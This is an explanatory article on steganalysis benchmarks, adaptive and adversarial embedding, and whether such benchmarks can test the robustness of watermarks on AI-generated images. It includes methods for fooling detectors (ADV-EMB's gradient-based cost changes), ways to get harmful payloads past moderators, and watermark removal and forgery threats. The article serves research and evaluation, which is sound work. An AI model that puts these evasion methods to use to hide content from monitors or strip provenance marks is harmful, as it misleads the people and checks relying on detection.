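# Can steganalysis benchmarks with adaptive embedders test the robustness of watermarks in AI-generated images?

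## Hidden signals in images and the two reasons for testing them

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message in a file, such as a photograph, so that outsiders do not suspect it is there. Digital watermarking also hides a signal in a file, but the signal carries information about the file itself, such as who owns it or which program made it. Both developed in the research field of information hiding, and they use similar tools. In images, both usually make changes too small for people to see, and both rely on software to find the signal.

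Steganalysis is the detection of steganography. A researcher collects untouched images and images with hidden messages, trains a detector to distinguish them, and counts its mistakes. A steganalysis benchmark fixes the images and the scoring rules so that different teams can compare results. In the more demanding benchmarks, adaptive embedders learn to hide messages in ways that escape the detectors, and the detectors then train again on the resulting images.

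Watermarks are now also used on a large scale to identify images made by generative AI. These provenance watermarks must survive cropping, compression and screenshots, as well as deliberate attempts to remove them. Steganalysis already has benchmarks with a built-in opponent, which raises the question of whether they could also test provenance watermarks.

### One picture, sent twice

Suppose Anna wants to tell her friend Ben where to meet by hiding a message in a picture of a lighthouse, which she made with an online image generator. Someone, known in the literature as the warden, is watching their messages. Anna and Ben have agreed on a key, a secret string of bits that determines where the message goes in the picture and how to read it. Anna's embedder, the program that writes the hidden signal, takes the original picture (the cover) and returns a stego image, which looks the same but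 carries the message. Ben reads it with the key. The warden doesn't have the key and runs a steganalyser, a detector that decides from the image alone whether it contains a hidden message.

Anna's scheme fails if the warden can tell with good confidence that this picture carries a message, even if the warden never reads it. Damage to the message matters much less, because in the standard setting the warden only inspects the pictures, and Anna can send another file if one arrives broken.

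Now suppose the same lighthouse picture goes out again, this time with no secret message. Before Anna sees it, the company behind the image generator hides a signal in it that means "our model made this". The company keeps the key, and its own detector checks for the signal, perhaps months later, when a newspaper wants to know where a picture came from and the copy in circulation is a cropped screenshot of a compressed upload. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's paper on its own watermark, contrasts this with steganography because the mark's existence doesn't have to be secret. The public may well know that the images carry a mark, and companies have talked openly about their plans to add one.

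The company fails if its detector misses the watermark in an altered copy of an image or falsely reports one in a camera photograph. It also fails if a forger adds the watermark to a real photograph and passes it off as AI-generated.

Anna's opponent runs the steganalyser, so Anna hopes it will miss her hidden message. A watermark's detector belongs to the people who embedded the mark, and for them a missed detection is the main failure.

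Both lighthouses should look clean to a human viewer, but the two cases differ more than this suggests. Invisibility to the eye is a much weaker property than undetectability, because a steganalyser can pick up statistical traces that no person would notice. Anna needs her hidden signal to be both invisible and undetectable. The company needs its signal to be invisible because its customers dislike visible flaws, but it is much less clear whether the signal must also be undetectable.

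### Keys, payloads and two kinds of error

Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, a survey of the field, set out the parts of a watermarking system in a notation that suits steganography nearly as well. A message $m$ of $k$ bits first passes through an error-correcting code. The code adds redundancy and yields a longer codeword $w$ of $n$ bits, from which a reader can recover $m$ even if some of the bits come out wrong. The key $K$ turns the codeword into a pattern, and the embedder works that pattern into the image $I$. In simplified form:

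$$I_w = \mathrm{Embed}(I;\, K, w)$$

The detector computes a score from the image and the key, and reports a mark if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. For provenance marks, detection is normally blind, meaning that the detector has the image but neither its prompt nor an unmarked original.

The survey's scheme loosely follows Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that outsiders may know the algorithm as long as they don't know $K$. The line between algorithm and secret is slightly less clear for neural-network watermarks. Anyone who holds the trained detector can test images at will, so the network itself needs guarding, much as a key does. Gowal and colleagues mention protections such as limiting queries to the detector and giving trusted customers only the network that writes the mark.

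The payload is the amount of hidden data. Steganographers usually measure it in bits per pixel (or, for JPEG files, in bits per nonzero JPEG coefficient, one of the numbers from which the format rebuilds the picture), while watermark designers tend to count bits per image. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining SynthID* that SynthID-O, the version of Google's watermark for outside partners, carries 136 bits in an image of 512 by 512 pixels. That is about 0.0005 bits per pixel. A fairly modest steganographic payload of 0.1 bits per pixel would put about 26,000 bits into the same image, nearly 200 times as many. Watermarks need to carry little information, so they can use the remaining capacity for redundancy. Some carry no message, and a detector checks only whether they are present. According to Rijo, SynthID separates detecting the mark from reading the payload, so a damaged image can still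 be identified as marked when its payload is unreadable.

Any detector with a threshold makes two kinds of error. A false alarm is an unmarked image reported as marked, and a missed detection is a marked image that the detector fails to flag. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed detections. Steganalysts commonly average the two error rates, whereas people who test watermarks fix the false-alarm rate at a low level and measure the share of marked images detected. Fixing a low false-alarm rate makes sense for a detector that people will use to judge strangers' images. At a rate of 0.1%, which Gowal and colleagues use to compare their system with its rivals, a million checks of unmarked images would produce about 1,000 false alarms, compared with 10,000 at 1%.

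### How a diffusion model turns noise into an image

Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to make pictures by learning to clean up damaged ones. In training, the developers take an image, or more often a compressed numerical version of it called a latent, $z_0$, and mix in random noise $\epsilon$ in a known proportion:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

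The quantity $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step, where the picture is almost intact, to nearly 0 at the last step $T$, where almost nothing but noise is left. A neural network takes $z_t$, the step number and usually a text description, and estimates the noise $\epsilon$. To make a new picture, the program draws random noise $z_T$, uses the network to estimate the noise in it, and subtracts part of that estimate. It repeats this, often a few dozen times, with the user's prompt guiding each estimate. The result is a clean latent, which another network, the image decoder, expands into pixels. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt.

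The embedder can therefore add a watermark either after the image is generated or during generation. A post-hoc watermark goes onto the finished image, much as Anna's message does. An in-generation watermark is added while the model is producing the image, for instance through the starting noise, so an unmarked version may never have existed. This is why the full embedding function of Cao and colleagues takes the prompt, the starting noise and the model's parameters as possible inputs alongside the image.

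### Provenance marks in use

Google's SynthID for images is a post-hoc mark. Gowal and Kohli (2023), in *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID*, announced it on 29 August 2023 as a beta for a limited number of business customers who used Imagen, Google's text-to-image model. One neural network adds a faint pattern to the finished image and a second one looks for it. (Cao and colleagues list SynthID as an in-generation method. Gowal and colleagues, who built it, describe a mark that goes on after generation and works with any generator, and on this they are the better authority.)

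The main argument for putting a watermark in the pixels is that the alternatives are weak. C2PA, an industry standard, records a file's origin in attached metadata, but as Gowal and colleagues point out, metadata is often lost by accident and anyone can remove it. A classifier can guess whether an image looks artificial, but even a correct guess doesn't identify the system that made it.

In 2025 Gowal and colleagues counted more than ten billion marked images and video frames. By October 2026 Google's figure was above 180 billion images and videos (Constantin, 2026, *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*). The hidden mark now also matters more to Google's labelling, because the company has let users remove its visible mark since August 2026 (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*).

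Access to the detector widened more slowly. In May 2025, Google invited journalists, media professionals and researchers to join a waitlist (*SynthID Detector*). On 7 October 2026, Kohli announced a standalone platform for checking online content (*We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, 2026). Anyone may use it. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page lists OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao among the partners whose output the platform covers, with Apple to follow. Users have to sign in, Constantin notes, and Google's checks in Search, the Gemini app and Chrome together handle over a million requests a day.

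A positive SynthID result does not distinguish an image made entirely by AI from one edited with AI. A negative result is even weaker evidence, because many generators do not use SynthID. Detection can also fail. Constantin recalls that in July 2026 Reuters found that Meta's separate checker missed Meta's own AI images after someone had cropped them, which takes no special skill.

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to add machine-readable marks that make AI-generated or manipulated content detectable, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set a later deadline of 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before that day. Both dates have passed, so the duty now covers old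 and new systems. Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

A watermark is one way to meet the duty. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted a voluntary code of practice as an adequate way to show compliance. CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated content* describes the code's two main techniques as digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, with an optional registry of fingerprints or logs. About 190 organisations have signed, and CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic among the signatories of the part for providers.

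The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page describes the marking solutions as "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible". The list includes robustness but not undetectability, so a provider that wants to show its mark is good enough needs evidence that the mark survives changes to the image.

### What a benchmark score would have to show

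Suppose a provenance watermark does very well on a steganalysis benchmark, meaning that the best steganalysers, newly trained against it, can barely separate marked images from unmarked ones. Does that score show that the mark will survive? Here, a mark survives if the key holder's detector, at a false-alarm rate fixed in advance, still finds it after ordinary editing and after deliberate attempts at removal.

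The answer depends on how three properties relate. Undetectability means that no one without the key can tell marked images from unmarked ones, and a steganalysis benchmark is directly relevant to this property. Robustness means that the key holder's detector can still find the mark after the image has changed. Watermark security means that unauthorised people cannot detect, read, write, alter or remove the mark by learning its secret. Authors disagree about where robustness ends and security begins. Cao and colleagues treat deliberate removal as a matter of robustness, while Gowal and colleagues treat it as a matter of security. It helps to sort attacks by method. Degrading the image until the mark is gone tests robustness, while working out the secret and using it tests security.

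Undetectability does not entail robustness. If an embedder altered only the last bit of a single pixel in a large photograph, most steganalysers could do little better than guess, but one round of JPEG compression would probably destroy the signal. A robust mark can also be easy to detect, and Gowal and colleagues remark that robust marking with a large payload becomes trivial once the mark need not be invisible. These extreme cases do not rule out using the benchmark to test robustness, which requires only that, among serious watermarks, the ones that escape steganalysers dependably tend to be the ones that survive. That is partly an empirical claim, and it could hold for one family of marks and fail for another.

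People often also ask the weaker question of whether the benchmark's methods could help those who test watermarks. Testers might borrow its controlled image collections, its practice of training a new detector each time the embedder changes, or its contest between two learning opponents, with the attacker now trying to erase the signal instead of detecting it. These methods could work even if steganalysis scores did not predict whether a watermark survives, because they would then be measuring something else.

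## Detectability and how steganalysis measures it

To test how well an embedder hides its messages, steganalysts make the stego images themselves, so they know which images contain a message.

### The cover-versus-stego protocol

The experimenter starts with several thousand images that carry no hidden message, called covers. The embedder hides a random message in a copy of each cover to make a stego image, normally with a new key for each image and the same payload throughout, such as 0.4 bits per pixel.

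Next, the experimenter divides the pairs into a training set, a small validation set and a test set, always keeping a cover and its stego version in the same set. If the clean lighthouse were in the training set and its stego version in the test set, a network might memorise the lighthouse and classify the stego version as clean. The experimenter trains the steganalyser on the labelled training images, uses the validation set to choose between versions of it, and scores the chosen version on the test images, which played no part in either earlier step.

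*Deep Learning for Image Steganography and Steganalysis* (Yousfi, 2022) extends Kerckhoffs's principle beyond the embedding algorithm by assuming that the warden also knows the size of the message and the kind of images the sender uses, though not the particular cover. Steganalysts call this the clairvoyant scenario. It deliberately favours the warden, because a scheme that escapes a well-informed warden should also escape one who knows less. In these experiments, researchers usually train a new detector for each embedder, and often for each payload.

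Many of these experiments contain no real messages. An embedding simulator calculates how often an ideal code would need to change each pixel, then changes pixels at random at those rates. If the changes were spread evenly, a payload of 0.4 bits per pixel would alter about one pixel in sixteen, each by a single step on a scale of 256 grey levels. Simulated images are good enough for training a steganalyser, which looks for the changes without reading the message. They can't be used to test robustness, because a recipient couldn't decode a message from them even before compression. A tester would have to remake the images with a working embedder and use a matching decoder.

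### BOSSbase, BOWS2 and ALASKA

According to Yousfi, the most popular image set combines two collections, BOSSbase and BOWS2. BOSSbase holds 10,000 photographs and comes from a 2010 contest called Break Our Steganographic System. Researchers usually convert the images to greyscale and shrink them from 512 by 512 pixels to 256 by 256. They train on 14,000 images from both collections, and keep 1,000 from BOSSbase for validation and 5,000 for testing.

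BOWS2 began as a contest in breaking watermarks. *Deep Learning for steganalysis is better than a Rich Model* (Pibre, Pasquet and colleagues, 2015) gives the contest's full name as Break Our Watermarking System and its dates as 17 July 2007 to 17 April 2008. Steganalysts later adopted the photographs but not the watermark-breaking task, so a steganalysis score on BOWS2 images is no evidence about watermark removal.

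The ALASKA contests used images closer to those people actually send. For ALASKA I, whose results appeared in 2019, the organisers released 50,000 raw camera images and a script for developing them in many ways. ALASKA II ran on Kaggle, a competition site, and had 75,000 JPEG images at three quality levels. Its organisers withheld the development and embedding scripts until the contest ended, so entrants couldn't make unlimited training data that exactly matched the contest images.

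All these collections consist of camera photographs. To apply the protocol to provenance marks, a tester would have to replace the photographs with AI-generated images. This is easy enough for a post-hoc mark, because the tester can keep the unmarked version of each image.

### Detection error, with a small example

The usual score is the detection error, $P_E$, which is the average of the false-alarm rate $P_{FA}$ and the missed-detection rate $P_{MD}$ at the best threshold $\tau$:

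$$P_E = \min_{\tau}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\left(P_{FA}(\tau) + P_{MD}(\tau)\right)$$

A perfect steganalyser has a $P_E$ of 0, and one that can only guess has a $P_E$ of 50%.

Suppose a crude steganalyser gives only four different scores, and that 1,000 covers and 1,000 stego images receive them as follows.

| Score | Covers | Stego images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 100 |
| 1 | 300 | 200 |
| 2 | 200 | 300 |
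| 3 | 100 | 400 |

If only a score of 3 counts as stego, the steganalyser raises false alarms on 10% of covers and misses 60% of stego images, for an average error of 35%. If 2 also counts, both rates are 30%, and so is the average. If 1 counts as well, the false alarm rate is 60% and the miss rate is 10%, again averaging 35%. $P_E$ is the lowest of these averages, 30%.

The same figure follows from the two distributions directly. Let $P$ be the distribution of covers and $Q$ that of stego images, and let $A$ be the set of images that a detector flags. The false-alarm rate is $P(A)$ and the missed-detection rate is $1 - Q(A)$, so the average error is

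$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - [\,Q(A) - P(A)\,]\right)$$

The largest value that the difference in square brackets can reach, over every possible set $A$, is called the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$, or $TV(P,Q)$. The best conceivable detector has the error

$$P_E^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - TV(P,Q)\right)$$

In the table, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the columns, or $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3) = 0.4$. This again gives 30%.

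A real steganalyser can do no better than $P_E^{*}$ and will probably do worse, so a low $P_E$ is stronger evidence about the embedder than a high one. If a steganalyser reaches a $P_E$ of 30% on a large test set, the distance between covers and stego images must be about 0.4 or more, and the embedder is at least that detectable. If the steganalyser only reaches 49%, the images may be almost alike, or a better steganalyser may be able to tell them apart.

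Christian Cachin's definition of steganographic security doesn't depend on any particular detector. It uses relative entropy,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

which is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A scheme is $\varepsilon$-secure if the relative entropy between covers and stego images is at most $\varepsilon$, and perfectly secure if it is zero. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, links this to the detection error. It says that $TV(P,Q) \le \sqrt{D(P\,\|\,Q)/2}$, so every steganalyser, including those that nobody has built yet, has

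$$P_E \ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}\right)$$

The relative entropy for the table is about 0.456, so the inequality guarantees an error of at least 26%, a little below the true 30%.

Nobody can calculate the relative entropy for real photographs because, as Yousfi points out, natural images are too complicated for the warden to know either distribution. Steganalysts therefore train the best detectors they can and report $P_E$, which estimates how well those detectors perform but doesn't guarantee how well others will.

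$P_E$ also gives both kinds of error equal weight, which doesn't suit every purpose. Yousfi plots a detector with a $P_E$ of 17.5% that misses 35.9% of stego images when the false-alarm rate is held at 5%. The ALASKA I organisers proposed reporting that miss rate, and ALASKA II used a measure that gives extra weight to performance at low false-alarm rates. The crude steganalyser in the table would be useless at the 0.1% false-alarm rate that Google DeepMind used for SynthID, because it gives its highest score to 10% of the covers.

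### Why detectors filter out the picture

Hiding a message changes an image far less than ordinary photographs differ from one another. *Deep Steganalysis* (2018) describes the stego signal as very weak and strongly affected by the content of the cover. A network that worked on plain pixels would mostly pick up differences between skies, walls and faces. Steganalysers therefore remove as much of the image content as they can and examine the remaining noise, called the residual.

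A high-pass filter does this by predicting each pixel from its neighbours and keeping the error. One of the simplest that Yousfi lists multiplies a pixel and its eight neighbours by these numbers and adds up the results:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 2 & -4 & 2 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The total is zero on a patch of even grey, and also where the brightness rises steadily across the patch, as it might in a clear sky. Raising one pixel by a single grey level changes the residual at that pixel to −4 and the residuals at its neighbours to 2 or −1. In a smooth area, these values stand out even though no one could see the change in the image. In grass or gravel, the residuals are already large, so the same change is much harder to detect. This is why modern embedders make most of their changes in such places.

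### From hand-built features to pretrained networks

Until the mid-2010s, researchers designed the measurements by hand. The best ones, known as rich models, pass the image through many filters, round the residuals to a few values and count how often each combination of values occurs in neighbouring pixels. For uncompressed images, the standard rich model produces 34,671 numbers per picture. An ensemble of many simple classifiers then decides by majority vote.

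Steganalysis detects large payloads much more reliably than small ones. Couchot, Guyeux and colleagues (2016), in *Steganalysis via a Convolutional Neural Network using Large Convolution Filters*, list earlier results for HUGO, an embedder that avoids smooth areas. In those results, a rich model had an error of 13% at 0.4 bits per pixel and 37% at 0.1. Kaziakhmedov, Dworetzky and Fridrich, in *Analyzing Quantitative Detectors for Content-Adaptive Steganography*, studied networks that estimate the length of the hidden message. With S-UNIWARD, which also favors textured areas, the best network's estimate began to respond only when an average image carried about 0.19 bits per pixel.

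These figures can't be extrapolated to show that a mark with a payload as small as SynthID-O's is undetectable, because a steganalyser responds to the changes made to the image. Steganographers use efficient codes to hide each bit with as few changes as possible, whereas a watermark designer can make many changes per bit so that it survives.

Convolutional neural networks learn their own filters from the training images. The first one for steganalysis to come close to the rich models appeared in early 2015, with an error 3 to 4 percentage points higher than theirs. Chaumont (2019) describes later designs in *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018*. XuNet, from 2016, kept one fixed high-pass filter at the front and learned the rest, with only about 50,000 adjustable parameters. Several XuNets combined roughly matched the rich models.

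Networks that recognise objects in photographs shrink the image, often by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, because moving an object a few pixels doesn't change what it is. This suits steganalysis poorly, and most steganalysis networks take the average instead, which Chaumont explains as a way to preserve the very faint stego noise. SRNet, which appeared online in September 2018, keeps the image at full size through the first seven of its twelve convolution blocks and learns even its first filters. Its $P_E$ was 31.3% against HILL, one of the strongest embedders of the time, at 0.1 bits per pixel. But Chaumont says SRNet needs more than 15,000 pairs of cover and stego images, while the smaller Yedroudj-Net, whose first filters are fixed, can learn from 4,000.

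The next advance came from outside steganalysis, from networks trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. In ALASKA II, contestants retrained such networks to find hidden messages, and Yousfi reports that they clearly beat SRNet. They did better still once Yousfi changed their first layer so that it no longer shrank the image. Kaziakhmedov and colleagues used a pretrained version of SRNet, called JIN-SRNet, as a starting point. It is first trained to tell ImageNet pictures from stego versions of the same pictures, and then trained further on the task at hand.

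Newer detectors aren't always better. Yousfi tested SRNet on nsF5, an older embedder for JPEG files, at 0.2 bits per nonzero coefficient and the highest JPEG quality. SRNet's error was 13.9%, while a rich model built for JPEG files had an error of 4.2%. SRNet worked from the decompressed pixels and missed a simple irregularity in the JPEG coefficients. When Yousfi added a small network that read the coefficients directly, the error fell to 2.0%. Testing with SRNet alone would have made nsF5 seem much harder to detect than it was.

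### The Stego Battlefield evaluation

*Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026), the most recent large comparison, tested 12 embedding methods against eight steganalysers. Seven of the methods hide one picture inside another, and five hide text. The payloads came from collections of hateful memes and malicious instructions, because the benchmark is about people using steganography to get harmful material past moderators. For covers, Sun and colleagues used 7,200 images from ALASKA II and the standard DIV2K set of high-quality photographs. They used 70% of the ALASKA II images for training.

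They report F1 scores instead of $P_E$. F1 combines the share of flagged images that are stego with the share of stego images that the detector flags, and a perfect score is 1. For scores near 1, the gap to 1 is roughly the average of the two error rates, so 0.98 means an error of about 2%. Low scores are harder to interpret. With equal numbers of covers and stego images, a detector that flags everything scores 0.667, although its $P_E$ is 50%.

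The table gives some of the results on ALASKA II covers. PSNR measures in decibels how close the stego image is to its cover, and a higher value means a closer match.

| Method | Hidden content | PSNR | Rich model | XuNet | SRNet | SiaStegNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMIH | image | 44.1 | 0.588 | 0.969 | 0.447 | 0.999 |
| StegFormer | image | 42.0 | 0.589 | 0.929 | 0.459 | 0.996 |
| UDH | image | 36.1 | 0.892 | 0.998 | 0.809 | 1.000 |
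| CRoSS | image | 19.9 | 0.923 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CLPSTNet | text | 41.6 | 0.509 | 0.851 | 0.456 | 0.981 |
| SteganoGAN | text | 40.2 | 0.567 | 0.815 | 0.525 | 0.883 |
| HiDDeN | text | 33.0 | 0.516 | 0.961 | 0.990 | 0.998 |

The best detectors found nearly all the stego images. SiaStegNet averaged 0.997 on hidden images and 0.969 on hidden text. It detected even DeepMIH's stego images, which were the closest to their covers.

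These scores come from hiding one colour picture inside another of the same size. An uncompressed colour picture takes 24 bits per pixel, which is an enormous payload by the standards of classical steganography, so the scores don't mean that detectors have overcome embedders like HILL. DeepMIH shifts pixel values by 1.26 levels on average, about twenty times the shift of roughly 0.06 levels that evenly spread changes at 0.4 bits per pixel would cause.

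SRNet's low scores also call for caution, because it did worse than the older XuNet on most of the methods that left the image closest to the original. A likely reason is that it was trained on about 5,000 ALASKA II covers, far fewer than Chaumont says it needs. CRoSS produces its stego images with a diffusion model instead of making small changes to the cover, so a detector could score 1.000 by recognising diffusion output, without finding any trace of the message. A test that compared watermarked AI images with ordinary photographs could have the same problem.

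Detectors did much worse on methods they hadn't trained on. After training on StegFormer, StegNet, another of the strongest, had an F1 score of 0.98 on that method but only 0.06 on DeepMIH and 0.01 on CRoSS. Scores that low are only possible if the detector misses almost all the stego images. Changing the covers could do just as much damage. XuNet's score fell from 0.97 to 0.02 on a method called DS when the covers came from DIV2K instead of ALASKA II. F1 depends on the detector's threshold, so choosing a new threshold, as $P_E$ allows, might recover some of this loss. But a warden who doesn't know which method Anna used has no obvious way to choose one.

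Unlike most steganalysis benchmarks, Stego Battlefield also checks whether the recipient can recover the hidden content. CLPSTNet recovered 98.3% of its text messages without error on ALASKA II covers, while HiDDeN recovered none. Sun and colleagues also uploaded ten DeepMIH images to each of X, Instagram and Facebook, then downloaded them. The hidden pictures survived on X and Instagram, which didn't compress the uploads further, but not on Facebook, which did. DeepMIH's detection scores didn't indicate that this would happen, so recovery had to be tested separately.

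### How one reused key changed the result

The 2015 experiment by Pibre and colleagues shows how much a score can depend on a detail of the protocol. They cut each BOSSbase picture into quarters and embedded messages with S-UNIWARD at 0.4 bits per pixel. A rich model had an average error of 24.67%. Their convolutional network had an error of 7.4%, a very large gain in a field where gains are often only one or two percentage points.

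The gain depended on a mistake in the embedding. The simulator had used the same key, and so the same pseudorandom numbers, for every image, so the changes tended to fall in the same places. Pibre and colleagues counted the changes at each position and found that some pixels never changed and others changed almost every time. A neural network can learn these positions, but a rich model gains little from them because it adds up its counts over the whole image. Even a network without convolutions, which treats every pixel position separately, had an error of only about 8.7%.

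The convolutional network's error rose to 45.31%, close to guessing, when each image was embedded with a different key. A larger network reduced the error to 38.10%, but the rich model still did far better. Pibre and colleagues added these results to a corrected version of the paper and published it under a more modest title, *Deep learning is a good steganalysis tool when embedding key is reused*.

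The reused key also explains the network's surprisingly low error of about 5% on photographs from cameras it had never seen, where the rich model's error was 48.29%, close to guessing. The network's learned map of positions works on any camera's pictures. Pibre and colleagues had first interpreted the result as natural robustness to new cameras. With fresh keys, the network's error on the new cameras was 42.07%, and the larger network's was 48.99%.

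Couchot and colleagues also used a single key a few months later, and a journal reviewer caught the mistake. They traced it to the embedding programs that both teams had downloaded from a laboratory at Binghamton University. In August 2016 they issued a corrected version of their paper with "same stego key" in the title.

In terms of the earlier formulas, each key $k$ has its own distribution of stego images, $Q_k$. With fresh keys, the warden faces the average of these distributions, and averaging can blur a pattern that is plain under any single key:

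$$TV\left(P,\ \mathbb{E}_k[Q_k]\right) \ \le\ \mathbb{E}_k\left[TV(P, Q_k)\right]$$

Using a new key for every image is the right test for steganography, because the sender and recipient can easily change keys that often. A watermark detector, however, receives images of unknown origin and must already have the right key to check them, so providers have a strong reason to use one key, or a small number, for millions of images. Some diffusion watermarks do this. A benchmark that changes the key for every image could therefore make a provenance watermark look much harder to detect than it would be in use.

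## Adaptive embedding and the contest with neural-network detectors

Steganographers use "adaptive" in two senses. A content-adaptive embedder fits its changes to the cover, so in a picture of a lighthouse it makes most of them in the rocks and very few in the sky. An adversarial embedder adapts to a detector, using a trained steganalyser to work out which changes would mislead it. Many recent embedders do both, but the distinction matters for a benchmark because a warden who has been fooled can train a new detector, whereas the picture's texture doesn't change.

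### Putting a price on each change

A content-adaptive embedder starts by giving every pixel $i$ a cost $\rho_i$, the price of raising or lowering that pixel by one grey level. The cost is high where a change would be easy to detect and low where texture would hide it. If $x$ is the cover and $y$ the stego image, the total cost, or distortion, is

$$D(x,y) = \sum_i \rho_i\,[\,y_i \neq x_i\,]$$

where the bracket is 1 for a changed pixel and 0 for an unchanged one. The sum treats each change as if its neighbours made no difference. That isn't true of real steganalysers, which respond to patterns across many pixels, but it makes the problem solvable.

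Anna wants to send $m$ bits at the lowest expected cost. Suppose the embedder changes pixel $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, going up or down equally often. It then has to solve

$$\min_{\pi}\ \sum_i \pi_i\,\rho_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i H(\pi_i) = m$$

Here $H(\pi) = -\pi\log_2(\pi/2) - (1-\pi)\log_2(1-\pi)$ is the number of bits that a pixel can carry when it changes with probability $\pi$. Wu and Wang (2025), in *Defining Cost Function of Steganography with Large Language Models*, give the solution:

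$$\pi_i = \frac{2e^{-\lambda\rho_i}}{1+2e^{-\lambda\rho_i}}$$

The number $\lambda$ is the same for every pixel. A larger $\lambda$ makes changes rarer, so the program tries different values until the pixels together carry exactly $m$ bits.

For example, a tiny cover has 1,000 pixels of smooth sky, each with a cost of 2, and 1,000 pixels of grass, each with a cost of 1. Anna wants to hide 800 bits in it, or 0.4 bits per pixel, which requires a $\lambda$ of about 2.57. The table compares the result with that of spreading the changes evenly.

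| Placement | Changes in sky | Changes in grass | All changes | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 62.5 | 62.5 | 125 | 188 |
| Content-adaptive | 12 | 133 | 144 | 156 |

The content-adaptive embedder changes more pixels but causes less total distortion. It still changes a few pixels in the sky, because rare changes each carry a lot of information. A single change among 1,000 pixels could be in any of 1,000 places, so its position alone carries about ten bits. Syndrome-trellis codes come close to this ideal in practice, and Ben can read the message without knowing how much distortion the embedder assigned to each pixel.

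Designers choose the costs largely by judgment. HILL runs a high-pass filter over the image to find areas that are hard to predict, then smooths the result with two low-pass filters so that low-cost pixels form continuous regions. S-UNIWARD measures how strongly a change would disturb the output of several directional filters, relative to their existing output. A pixel on a clean edge keeps a high cost because it is easy to predict along the edge. J-UNIWARD applies the same idea to JPEG coefficients, and most of the experiments below start from its costs.

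The designers of such formulas tested them against existing detectors and adjusted them until the detectors' error rose. *Explicit Optimization of min max Steganographic Game* (Bernard, Bas and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a game that researchers were already playing by hand, usually without publishing the failed attempts.

The warden can also estimate the embedding costs, because the stego image is nearly identical to the cover. Some steganalysers therefore give extra weight to the areas where changes are most likely. *CNN-based Steganalysis and Parametric Adversarial Embedding* (Shi, Tondi and colleagues, 2019) cites a warning by Schöttle and colleagues that content-adaptive embedding may be less secure than random placement against a warden who does this.

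### How ADV-EMB uses a detector's gradients

Neural networks that classify images can be fooled by adversarial examples, which are images with small changes calculated to produce a wrong answer. Anna can't add such changes to a finished stego image because they would damage the message. Tang, Li and colleagues (2018) solved this in *CNN Based Adversarial Embedding with Minimum Alteration for Image Steganography* by altering the embedding costs before the message goes in. They called their method AMA in this first version, but researchers know it as ADV-EMB.

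Anna needs a trained detector whose gradients she can compute. For each coefficient, the gradient shows whether a small increase would make the detector more or less likely to classify the image as stego. ADV-EMB divides the coefficients into a common group and an adjustable group, and hides part of the message in the common group at ordinary J-UNIWARD costs. It then computes the gradients and, in the adjustable group, halves the cost of every change that pushes the detector towards "cover" and doubles the cost of the opposite change. It hides the rest of the message in the adjustable group at these new costs.

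The adjustable group is empty at first. If the detector still classifies the image as stego, the program starts again with the group enlarged by a tenth of all coefficients. If this fails even with every coefficient in the group, the program uses an ordinary J-UNIWARD image instead.

Doubling or halving a cost has a large effect because the probability of a change depends exponentially on its cost. ADV-EMB also works on pixels, and a grass pixel from the example cost 1 to change in either direction. If the gradient favours an increase, going up now costs 0.5 and going down costs 2. With $\lambda$ still at 2.57, an increase becomes about 47 times as likely as a decrease. The direction of the change then carries hardly any information, so the embedder has to change more coefficients to fit the same message. This is one reason to keep the adjustable group small. Tang and colleagues also expected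 a large group to leave traces of its own.

For their main experiments, Tang and colleagues used 500,000 pictures from ImageNet, converted to greyscale and saved at JPEG quality 75. ADV-EMB attacked a 20-layer detector for JPEG files by Guanshuo Xu, which later papers call XuNet, though it is deeper than the small XuNet of 2016. They trained it on half the pictures and their J-UNIWARD versions, and kept 100,000 of the others for testing. They also tried GFR and DCTR, two steganalysers with hand-built features, which the embedder hadn't attacked. The table shows the average error at 0.4 bits per nonzero coefficient.

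| Steganalyser | J-UNIWARD | ADV-EMB, detector unaware | ADV-EMB, detector retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| XuNet | 18.1% | 58.5% | 25.8% |
| GFR | 30.4% | 35.3% | 34.2% |
| DCTR | 36.2% | 38.1% | 37.9% |

Before it was trained on ADV-EMB's output, XuNet missed 99.6% of the stego images. Its average error could rise above 50% because its threshold was fixed, whereas $P_E$ uses the best threshold for the images being tested. Training XuNet on ADV-EMB's output removed most of ADV-EMB's advantage.

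The remaining advantage was useful to Anna. A retrained XuNet detected ADV-EMB at 0.4 bits per coefficient about as well as J-UNIWARD at 0.3, so Anna could send a third more data at roughly the same risk.

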